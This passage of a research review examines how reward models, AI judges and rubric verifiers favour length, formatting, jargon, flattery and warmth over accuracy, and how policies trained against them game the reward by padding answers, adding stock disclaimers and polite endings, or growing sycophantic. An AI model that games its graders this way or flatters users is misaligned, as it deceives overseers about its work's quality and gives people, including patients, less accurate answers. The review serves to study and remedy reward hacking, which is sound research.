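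Reweighting can make a judge value friendliness less, but it can't help the judge recognise false statements. Reweighting also depends on the labels. Part of the gain came from RM-Bench, a dataset from which the researchers took pairs of a plain correct answer and a longer, more heavily formatted wrong one. After reweighting, several judges reached almost perfect agreement there, which they could have done by penalising length and formatting without checking any facts. Without that dataset, the average gain was 4.0 points instead of 5.5.

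## Reward models trained on preferences

Prompted judges receive instructions about what to grade. A reward model trained on preferences receives only pairs of answers and the winner of each pair, so it can learn to reward tone even if nobody intended it to. Researchers have shown convincingly that reward models learn unintended preferences for length and formatting. The evidence on emotional tone is weaker, and some of it suggests that reward models give higher scores to colder answers.

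### How a taste for tone gets in

In the preference datasets that Cao and colleagues examined, raters preferred the friendlier answer 64% of the time. Suppose the raters ignored friendliness and always chose the more accurate answer, which happened to be the friendlier one in 64 out of 100 pairs. A reward model that could not detect accuracy would fit these labels best by giving the friendlier answer a bonus of ln(0.64/0.36), or 0.58 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

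Now suppose that the reward model can pick out the more accurate answer with probability q, and that its mistakes have nothing to do with tone. The best-fitting score gap between the friendly answer and the cold one is then

0.58 ± ln(q / (1 − q))

with a plus sign if the friendly answer looks more accurate and a minus sign if the cold one does. At q = 0.8 the second term is 1.39, so the answer that looks more accurate always wins. At q = 0.6 the term is only 0.41, and the friendly answer wins even when it looks less accurate. The bonus for friendliness is the same in both cases. The difference is whether the reward model detects accuracy well enough to outweigh it.

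Such a reward model makes good use of its data, because friendliness predicts accuracy in it. Rewarding friendliness becomes a problem when a policy learns to add friendly phrases without making its answers more accurate.

### Telling right from wrong when style misleads

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, measured how well reward models detect errors and how easily style outweighs them. They tested nearly 40 reward models on pairs of a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, mostly written by GPT-4o. Each answer came in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. The pairs therefore varied in length and formatting but not in emotion. These are the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best average:

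| Style of the wrong answer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Shorter or plainer than the correct one | 89.0% |
| Same as the correct one | 74.7% |
| Longer or more formatted than the correct one | 46.6% |

The model's average accuracy was only 61% in mathematics and 55% in code, where guessing would give 50%. When style favoured the wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 28% and 31%. On safety questions, which tested whether it preferred refusals of harmful requests and help with harmless ones, its average was 96%. This fits the illustration, in which style determines the choice when the reward model can barely detect the error.

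In one example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the false version's score to 4.66, an increase about 19 times as large as the drop from the error.

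The test's open-ended questions are somewhat unfair to reward models. The concise answers averaged 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and the long formatted ones more than 400, so a long answer with one error could still contain much more useful information. This objection doesn't apply to mathematics, where the wrong answers had wrong final results. Not every model preferred longer answers. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct did better when the wrong answer was longer (69.4%) than when it was shorter (57.5%).

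Some developers try to prevent this problem by having a reward model score correctness and verbosity separately. Liu and colleagues examined one such model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and found that its correctness score clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only on safety questions. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, which limits how much a separate correctness score can help.

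Liu and colleagues also compared policies trained against four of the reward models. The better a reward model resisted misleading style, the less its policy's benchmark score depended on length and markdown. The result is only suggestive because it covers four reward models, but it provides evidence about the effects of training, which most tests of critics don't.

### Changing one feature at a time

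Real answers differ in many ways at once, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, changed one feature at a time and tried to keep the rest the same. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote that version to have less of it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that both answers would share any quirks that rewriting introduces. They made 100 pairs for each of five features. Four reward models scored every pair, and three people judged it.

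| Added feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Change in the reward models' rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | About as often | −10.0 points |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | −29.8 |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | −7.9 |

The reward models chose answers with lists no more often than people did, but they chose longer answers and answers with more jargon far too often. The result for vagueness may partly reflect the preference for lists. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues give, the vague answer is a series of short labelled points, while the specific one is ordinary prose.

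These percentages show how often a feature decided the comparison, not how much it added to the score. If two answers are otherwise equal, a bonus of 0.01 for jargon wins every time, just as a bonus of 2 would, but the two bonuses would affect a policy in training very differently. The percentages are therefore good evidence that the biases exist, but not of how strong they are.

Sycophancy is the feature closest to affective tone, although it mixes warm phrasing with agreement with the user's opinion. Each pair of responses answered a question that stated an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" One response validated the user and mirrored the user's language, and the other had no such phrases. The reward models chose the sycophantic response slightly less often than people did. Three prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet)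 chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable with Zhou and colleagues' far better results for flattery, because the flattering answers in their test were also worse answers. A small bonus for flattery would decide most comparisons between equally good answers, but few between unequal ones.

Human judgments are a weak standard for sycophancy, because the raters agreed with one another only about as often as chance would predict. The researchers counted a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three people voting at random would average 75%. The raters averaged 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. The reward models' choices differed from the majority's on about 41% of the sycophancy pairs, but given the low agreement, these may not have been mistakes. For vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves, agreement was 85.7%.

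### Tracing the biases to the training data

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one answer used a list, the one with the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the one with jargon was preferred 54.4% of the time.

People chose the answer with added jargon in only 21% of the controlled pairs, yet answers with jargon were preferred in slightly more than half of their comparisons in the training data. Probably the jargon there often came with real expertise, and the reward models learned to score the vocabulary itself highly. This is the same process as in the illustration, with jargon in place of friendliness. This explanation is unproven because Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a reward model on data without the imbalance to see whether the bias disappeared.

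The researchers tried to train the biases out. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, mixing in some ordinary examples for lists and jargon. Disagreement with people fell by 22.7 points for vagueness and 17.0 for jargon, while scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. For length, the reward models chose the padded answer less often, but their disagreement with people did not clearly fall.

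Retraining made little difference to sycophancy. The 7.9-point drop could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −22.8 to 6.9), and disagreement with people rose by a similarly uncertain 3.8 points. There was little to correct because the reward models had not favoured sycophancy more than people did before retraining.

The method also has a drawback for tone, because the feature appears only in the losing answers of the new examples, which teaches a reward model to penalise it everywhere. That may do little harm when the feature is padding, but if it were warmth, the model would learn to mark down sympathy even in a reply to a frightened patient.

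### Warm and cold answers

For *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 24 questions that touch on personal values, such as whether to believe in God, and then rewrite the answers in contrasting styles, including warm and cold. They tested two trained reward models and four language models prompted as judges. When given no information about the user, the models tended to favour the cold, formal versions, and most also favoured longer and more confident ones.

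This is the most direct test of whether reward models like warmth, and the result goes against the usual worry that they do. But GPT-4o was instructed to make the warm versions "extremely warm", and one includes the advice to do "what makes your heart sing and your spirit soar". Many people would prefer the formal version too, though Ghate and colleagues did not ask any people which they preferred. A reward model could penalize gushing and still reward an ordinary kind sentence.

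The experiment mainly tested whether a model follows a user's stated preference, for example for warm or plain answers. Each user profile contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. Given the whole profile, the best model chose the right answer just under 75% of the time, compared with about 63% for the trained reward model built on Qwen. Accuracy was about three points lower when the answers differed in warmth than when they differed in another style.

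Given only the relevant preferences, the models were more than 99% accurate, partly because Ghate and colleagues had kept only questions that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly under that condition. Still, the result suggests that the models could recognise a warm answer and struggled mainly to find the relevant preference in a long profile.

When one answer matched the user's preferred style and the other matched the user's values, reward models chose the style match 33 percentage points more often. Ghate and colleagues call this a bias towards style over substance. But "substance" in this test means agreement with the user's beliefs, and a reward model that always rewarded such agreement would be sycophantic. The result is not evidence about whether reward models prefer style to accuracy.

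More recent reward models also have trouble adapting to the style a user needs. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on requests that each called for one of four differently written answers. One request was for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another was for an explanation suited to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best reward model scored the fitting answer higher in 70% of pairs and ranked it first of four 49% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The Skywork model that led RM-Bench in 2024 was right on 65% of pairs. The answers varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, so RMGAP doesn't show whether reward models have become better at judging when warmth is appropriate.

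### Which attributes raise the score

These tests all began with a list of features chosen in advance. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to propose reasons why one answer had scored higher than another. To test a reason, they added the behaviour it described to the lower-scoring answer, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and checked whether the scores moved as expected.

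The behaviours that recurred across many explanations for the reward model RM-Mistral-7B included answering directly with little digression, breaking a process into ordered steps, and using "friendly, validating, or engaged conversational framing". This is the clearest sign that a trained reward model can favour warmth. But He and colleagues don't report how much each behaviour counted, so friendliness may have mattered much less than directness. Even their best explainer's reasons passed both checks less than half of the time.

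They also picked out six habits that might raise RM-Mistral-7B's scores without improving an answer: padding, polished wording, restating the user's situation, widening the scope, sounding decisive, and adding precise-looking uncertainty. Only restating the user's situation has much to do with emotion, since it can include repeating the user's feelings to seem empathetic.

He and colleagues then gave three reward models extra training, either on examples that penalised these habits or on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows the results on the part of RewardHackBench that tests resistance to sycophantic answers.

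| Reward model | Before | After ordinary preference data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 68.6% | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 77.6% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 79.5% | 76.2% | 77.1% |

Training on ordinary preference data made all three reward models more vulnerable to sycophancy, even though it raised their overall scores on the same benchmark. He and colleagues do not comment on this, but it comes closest to directly demonstrating that preference data can make reward models favor flattery, because each model is compared with itself. Resistance to sycophancy dropped by 2 to 5 points, and without a measure of uncertainty, the smallest drop could easily be due to chance.

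### How much of the bias comes from people

The illustration at the start assumed raters who cared only about accuracy and always recognised it. Real raters do neither, so part of the bias is already in the labels. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked errors in models' answers and another rated the answers' overall quality. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did.

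The researchers then instructed the models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful checks of a smaller sample. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought that the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when the researchers had found fewer. (The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

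This problem is harder to fix than the one in the illustration, where a reward model that could detect every error would always choose the more accurate answer. If raters reward false statements because they sound confident, even that model would learn to reward confidence. Hosking and colleagues also found that assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with rated quality, and that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too. Assertiveness conveys confidence, and an assertive answer can still be cold.

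Votes on Chatbot Arena allow a comparison between emotional tone and other kinds of style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that started the site, explains how Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang corrected the rankings for length and markdown. They added style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

Each β is the strength of a model, each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on the vote. LMSYS divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so that 20 tokens against 40 counts for much more than 500 against 520. Arena used the same method for its analysis of tone, which also counted emoji. The original post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, lists these coefficients among others:

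| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Markdown headers | 0.029 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Number of emoji | −0.004 |

Length had more than five times the effect of any tone, and a very positive tone had about the same effect as headers. Without length and formatting in the model, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042. So about a third of the apparent benefit of a very positive tone came from those answers being longer or more heavily formatted.

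Controlling for length and markdown moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. When the controls also included tone and emoji, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell and Claude 3.7 rose, though length and formatting probably account for much of that. The corrected ranking isn't necessarily right because, as LMSYS points out, a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the correction may then remove credit the model earned.

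Developers also train models on such votes and ratings, as OpenAI did for the flattering GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Liu and colleagues tested reward models that were each trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different source. The one trained on Chatbot Arena votes averaged 52.2% on RM-Bench, little better than guessing, and the one trained on HH-RLHF, an older set of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, averaged 60.1%. Both learned from people's choices, so the source of the human feedback matters a good deal. Some of the gap may come from RM-Bench's safety questions, which resemble the harmlessness judgments in HH-RLHF.

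## Reinforcement learning against rubrics

Developers who write a rubric state in advance what makes an answer good, which a reward model would have to infer from votes. The reward should therefore favor friendly answers only if the rubric includes friendliness as a criterion or the verifier is already biased toward it. Gunjal and colleagues improved models' medical and science answers by training them against rubrics. Later experiments showed that a model trained this way can raise its rubric score while giving worse answers, mostly by adding content that looks substantive.

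### From criteria to a reward

In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues used, the verifier marks each criterion as met (g = 1) or not met (g = 0). Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for a feature the answer should have and negative for one it should avoid. The reward is

R = [Σ w × g (wanted features) + Σ |w| × (1 − g) (unwanted features)] / Σ |w|

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reprints a 16-criterion rubric for a question about the usual age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. The table shows three of the criteria, shortened and with invented weights.

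| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that the injury is most common between ages 1 and 4 | 5 |
| Has a section titled "Upper Age Limit", which says the injury is less common after 5 and very rare after 7 | 3 |
| Contains the exact phrase "ligament laxity" | 2 |

A one-sentence answer with the right age range scores 5/10, or 0.5, and so does an answer with the wrong range that has the section and the phrase. An answer that meets all three criteria and then recommends a dangerous treatment scores 1.0. A fourth criterion with a weight of −4 for false medical statements would cut that to 10/14, or 0.71, if the verifier detected the false statement.

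Mahmoud and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes 16 answers to each question, and the method compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. A criterion that all 16 answers meet, or that none meets, has no effect on the comparison. A disclaimer that appears in three of the 16 answers can therefore become common quickly, but training cannot directly reinforce a diagnosis that the policy never reaches.

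### Verifiers that give too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four runs, two on 12,519 medical questions and two on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of AI-written rubrics. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run. Three stronger models that took no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded Qwen's answers against the same rubrics.

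Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just started to credit. They calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rising share of wrong credits doesn't by itself show that the policy was getting better at exploiting the verifier. Suppose that at every check the verifier wrongly credits 4 new criteria in 100. Early in training it also correctly credits 6 new criteria, but later, when the easy improvements are gone, it correctly credits only 2. The share of wrong credits then rises from 40% to 67%, even though the verifier's error rate hasn't changed.

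The total scores are better evidence. GPT-4o-mini's medical scores rose until near the end of training, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The two sets of scores can diverge like this only if wrong credits accumulate.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker verifier, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Training with the weaker verifier still improved the policy overall on this measure, but most of the training after step 200 either didn't help or did harm.

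Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds of error. The examples below are invented, using the elbow rubric.

- In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the verifier accepted some of them. An answer might say that the injury is less common after 5 but leave out that it is very rare after 7.
- In 35%, the verifier credited something that the answer never stated. It might treat advice not to lift a toddler by the hand as an explanation of loose ligaments.
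- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but made a different or vaguer claim. "Young children are most at risk" might pass for a peak between ages 2 and 3.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, with the three types in nearly the same proportions. None of the types involves tone, but the method could hardly have found one that did, because the researchers told GPT-5.4 to describe each error by naming the structural requirement that the verifier had failed to enforce. An error caused by a kind phrase would still have ended up in one of these groups.

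The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers that medical experts had labeled pass or fail, the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini 76.3. The panel matched the experts only about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, so some of the 15–21% of credits it rejected may have been correct. Panel error can't explain the 65% rejected under GPT-4o-mini.

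### What the rubrics left out

Even a perfect verifier can only check what is in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues took the policy from the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. When it judged without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. These are the average ratings without rubrics, on a scale of 1 to 7:

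| Quality | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The judges without rubrics still had instructions to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of false claims, from 1 for five or more to 7 for none. The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long (5,778 characters against 2,086), so they would probably have contained more false claims even if each claim was as reliable as before.

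Something like that seems to have happened. As answers to the same question met more criteria during training, they contained more claims, including more false ones, but the proportion of false claims did not rise with the number of criteria met. This is still a loss of quality, because a patient who acts on a false claim isn't helped by the true ones around it, but it isn't evidence that the model knew less medicine.

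Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% was on criteria that check whether claims are true or whether the answer avoids something. During training, the share of presence criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The explanation is plausible, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should include but not every way it might mislead. But the evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't train a policy on a more balanced rubric. They also ran each configuration only once.

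They also repeated the comparison on HealthBench, where presence criteria have 76.1% of the weight, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. They attribute the smaller effects to HealthBench's better balance, but that can't explain these ratings, because the policy had not trained on HealthBench's criteria and the judges who gave the ratings did not see them. The smaller drop may be due to length, since the trained policy's answers to HealthBench questions were only 1.7 times as long as the original model's.

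### HealthBench as a measure

Much of this research uses HealthBench as its outside check. It contains 5,000 medical conversations, and a model, usually GPT-4.1, marks each answer against physicians' criteria. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), two physicians agree 55% to 75% of the time on whether an answer meets a criterion, and the model agrees with physicians about as often. A difference of a point or two between models therefore means little. HealthBench penalises mistakes more than RubricHub does. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 HealthBench criteria, and 30% of them describe content to avoid.

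HealthBench scores also depend on length. To allow for this, the developers of a newer version subtract a penalty from the score s of an answer with ℓ characters:

adjusted score = s − c × (ℓ − 2000)

For the hardest questions, *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) sets c at 0.0000784, so every extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by 7.8 points out of 100. After this adjustment, the medical model KMed-31B scored 25.25 and GPT-5.6-sol scored 41.21. Their answers averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters respectively, which implies that KMed-31B led by roughly 42 to 39 before the adjustment.

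Extra length seems to help mainly when it covers more criteria. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that two models scored higher on clinical cases when the prompt asked for more detail. But in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), one model's answers averaged about 230 characters and another's about 520, and their mean scores were nearly equal (0.875 and 0.868). Over thousands of attempts, training can reinforce the additions that meet a criterion, so a policy can learn to write longer answers that score higher.

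### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) supplies part of the missing experiment by keeping the criteria fixed and changing how they are combined. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B on ordinary medical rubrics, which add up the weights of the criteria an answer meets. The model's HealthBench score on question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' shared criteria, which assess whether an answer handles the situation properly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text.

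They also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured the effect on the reward. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy that omits the main recommendation can therefore still gain reward overall by mentioning a medical term.

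To stop this trade, the researchers sorted the criteria into groups and gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group. This recovered a third of the loss without changing the criteria's wording. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Their full method also cancels a group's credit if the answer has a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, up from 26.0 but still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

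The policy's medical knowledge changed much less. On MedQA, a set of exam questions with known answers, ordinary rubric training lowered the score from 65.2 to 62.6, and for a larger model only from 69.0 to 68.9. The policy got worse at judging what to tell a particular patient, and most of that decline would not show up in an exam score. The result also doesn't extend to every task, since in separate runs on writing and dialogue, judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained policies.

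### More content, not more warmth

The rubric score in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run rose by 13.5 points out of 100. Multiplying each category's weight by its improvement gives that category's contribution to the gain.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 6.2 |
| Lists items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
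| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.8 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Is correct or avoids something | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −0.2 |

Style and communication, a category that covers plain language as well as manner, contributed about 5% of the gain. Most of the rest came from facts, lists and stock warnings to see a doctor. This policy learned to look thorough, so a preference for pleasant manners doesn't explain why its answers got worse under an AI critic.

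No one rated the answers for warmth, so they may also have become somewhat friendlier. But the rubrics did little to reward warmth, and the run doesn't show what a policy would do if the verifier rewarded it.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested that by building the bias into the reward. One judge scored Qwen3-4B's answers against the rubric on a scale of 0 to 1. A second judge checked for one irrelevant feature, and answers that had it earned a bonus of 0.5. In the run on tone, the feature was a polite or reassuring ending.

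On HealthBench questions, the policy started to exploit the tone bonus for warm endings at about step 68, sooner than it exploited a bonus for stock phrases (step 91) or for praising its own answer (step 460). Ordinary rubric training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the tone bonus raised it only to 43.2, about a tenth of the gain.

This is the closest these experiments come to the invented case at the start of the report, in which training moves towards tone because tone is easy to improve. Qwen3-4B could produce a warm ending on request 99% of the time. In theory the loss should be temporary, because the bonus cancels out of the comparison once all the answers in a group end warmly. A longer run might have closed the gap.

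The experiment can't show how large the problem is in practice. A bonus worth half the rubric is probably much larger than any real verifier's bias toward kind endings, and the result comes from a single run. Lowering a separate bonus for stock phrases from 0.5 to 0.3 delayed the exploitation from step 91 to step 133 but didn't prevent it. The same tone bonus had no visible effect when the policy trained on general instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite endings were too rare there for the policy to discover them, which fits how GRPO works.

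### Remedies

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, replacing GPT-4o-mini with a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even so, judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy only 37.6% of the time in the science run.

Developers can also stop training earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the policy the rubric while it wrote answers, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so developers can use it to decide when to stop without running an expensive panel. The gap would not reveal anything the rubric omits, because it compares the policy only with its own answers written using that rubric.

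To detect biases like the planted one, Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares early and late answers in the training log. It placed the start of the tone exploitation at step 75, seven steps after the actual start. Simpler monitors that checked sampled steps one at a time missed the exploitation.

Rubric Dropout changes the reward by leaving out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, the same ones for every answer to a question. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only some of the time. Yang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers to new questions. The table shows the average of Claude's scores late in training.

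| Model and test | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, HealthBench Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 8B, ResearchQA (science) | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA (science) | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |

The science gains are fairly convincing because the smallest model also improved at both dropout rates. The medical gains are not convincing. The largest, 3.0 points for the 4B model, came from one of two runs with the same settings, and the other run scored 23.1, slightly below the model without dropout. Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On ResearchQA, without dropout, the 8B model fell 21.5 points from its best score, and with 50% dropout it fell 16.4 points.

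The 8B model's improvement on HealthBench Hard was in clinical content. With 50% dropout, it met 44.0% of the criteria on adapting to the patient's context, up from 31.3%, while communication barely changed (35.9% against 35.4%). Dropping similar criteria together worked somewhat better than dropping them one by one. This might be because criteria can overlap. In the elbow rubric, two of the 16 criteria require the same peak age, so when only one is dropped, a policy can still earn credit for that age from the other.

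The remaining approach is to repair the rubric before training starts, because AI-written rubrics are often flawed. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on 150 questions without a supportable answer. For 8 to 26% of the questions, depending on the model that wrote the rubric, an unsupported answer could score at least as high as an honest one.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in a rubric, and another revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the revision adds a check on the location. After up to seven rounds, the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics straight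 from the model and 74.0% for those from the best rival method. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain didn't come from longer rubrics.

Policies trained on these rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with policies trained on other rubrics. They led every comparison that corrected for length or style, including two where a rival was slightly ahead before the correction. The researchers call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. They did not test medical questions or count false claims, and the final judge was another language model, GPT-4.1.

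## Models trained to be warm

The planted bonus slowed a small model's progress on medical questions, but it rewarded only reassuring endings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to write warmly throughout, and all five then made more factual errors. Their training used no AI critic, so the experiment tests only whether competence falls as tone becomes warmer. A reply from October 2026 attributes the errors to the training data rather than the warmth. Neither study includes the other's comparison, and the evidence that warmth reduces accuracy is stronger for large models than for small ones.

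### Warm rewriting and factual errors

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 answers in a warmer style while keeping the exact meaning and facts, and compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o to imitate the rewritten answers.

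The tests covered medicine (MedQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (TriviaQA) and requests for disinformation, where a refusal counted as correct. The researchers reworded the medical exam questions so that, for example, a 15-year-old boy became "my brother".

| Test | Rise in error rate after warm training |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 points |
| Disinformation | 5.4 points |
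| TriviaQA | 4.9 points |

The average rise was 7.4 percentage points, from starting rates of 4% to 35%. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests, so it probably describes particular models or harder conditions.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user was deferential. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. When the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. It was 12.1 when the user suggested a wrong answer and was also emotional, and 6.8 when the user did neither. Sycophancy therefore explains only part of the gap, because more than half of it remained when the user had given no opinion to agree with.

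The warm models had not become less capable in general. They did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The one exception was the small Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm answers were shorter, but correcting for length reduced the average loss only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the trade-off from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind, or from raters who prefer warmth to correctness.

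### The cold comparison

To check whether fine-tuning itself had raised the error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These "cold" models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below. They were consistently lower than the warm models' error rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

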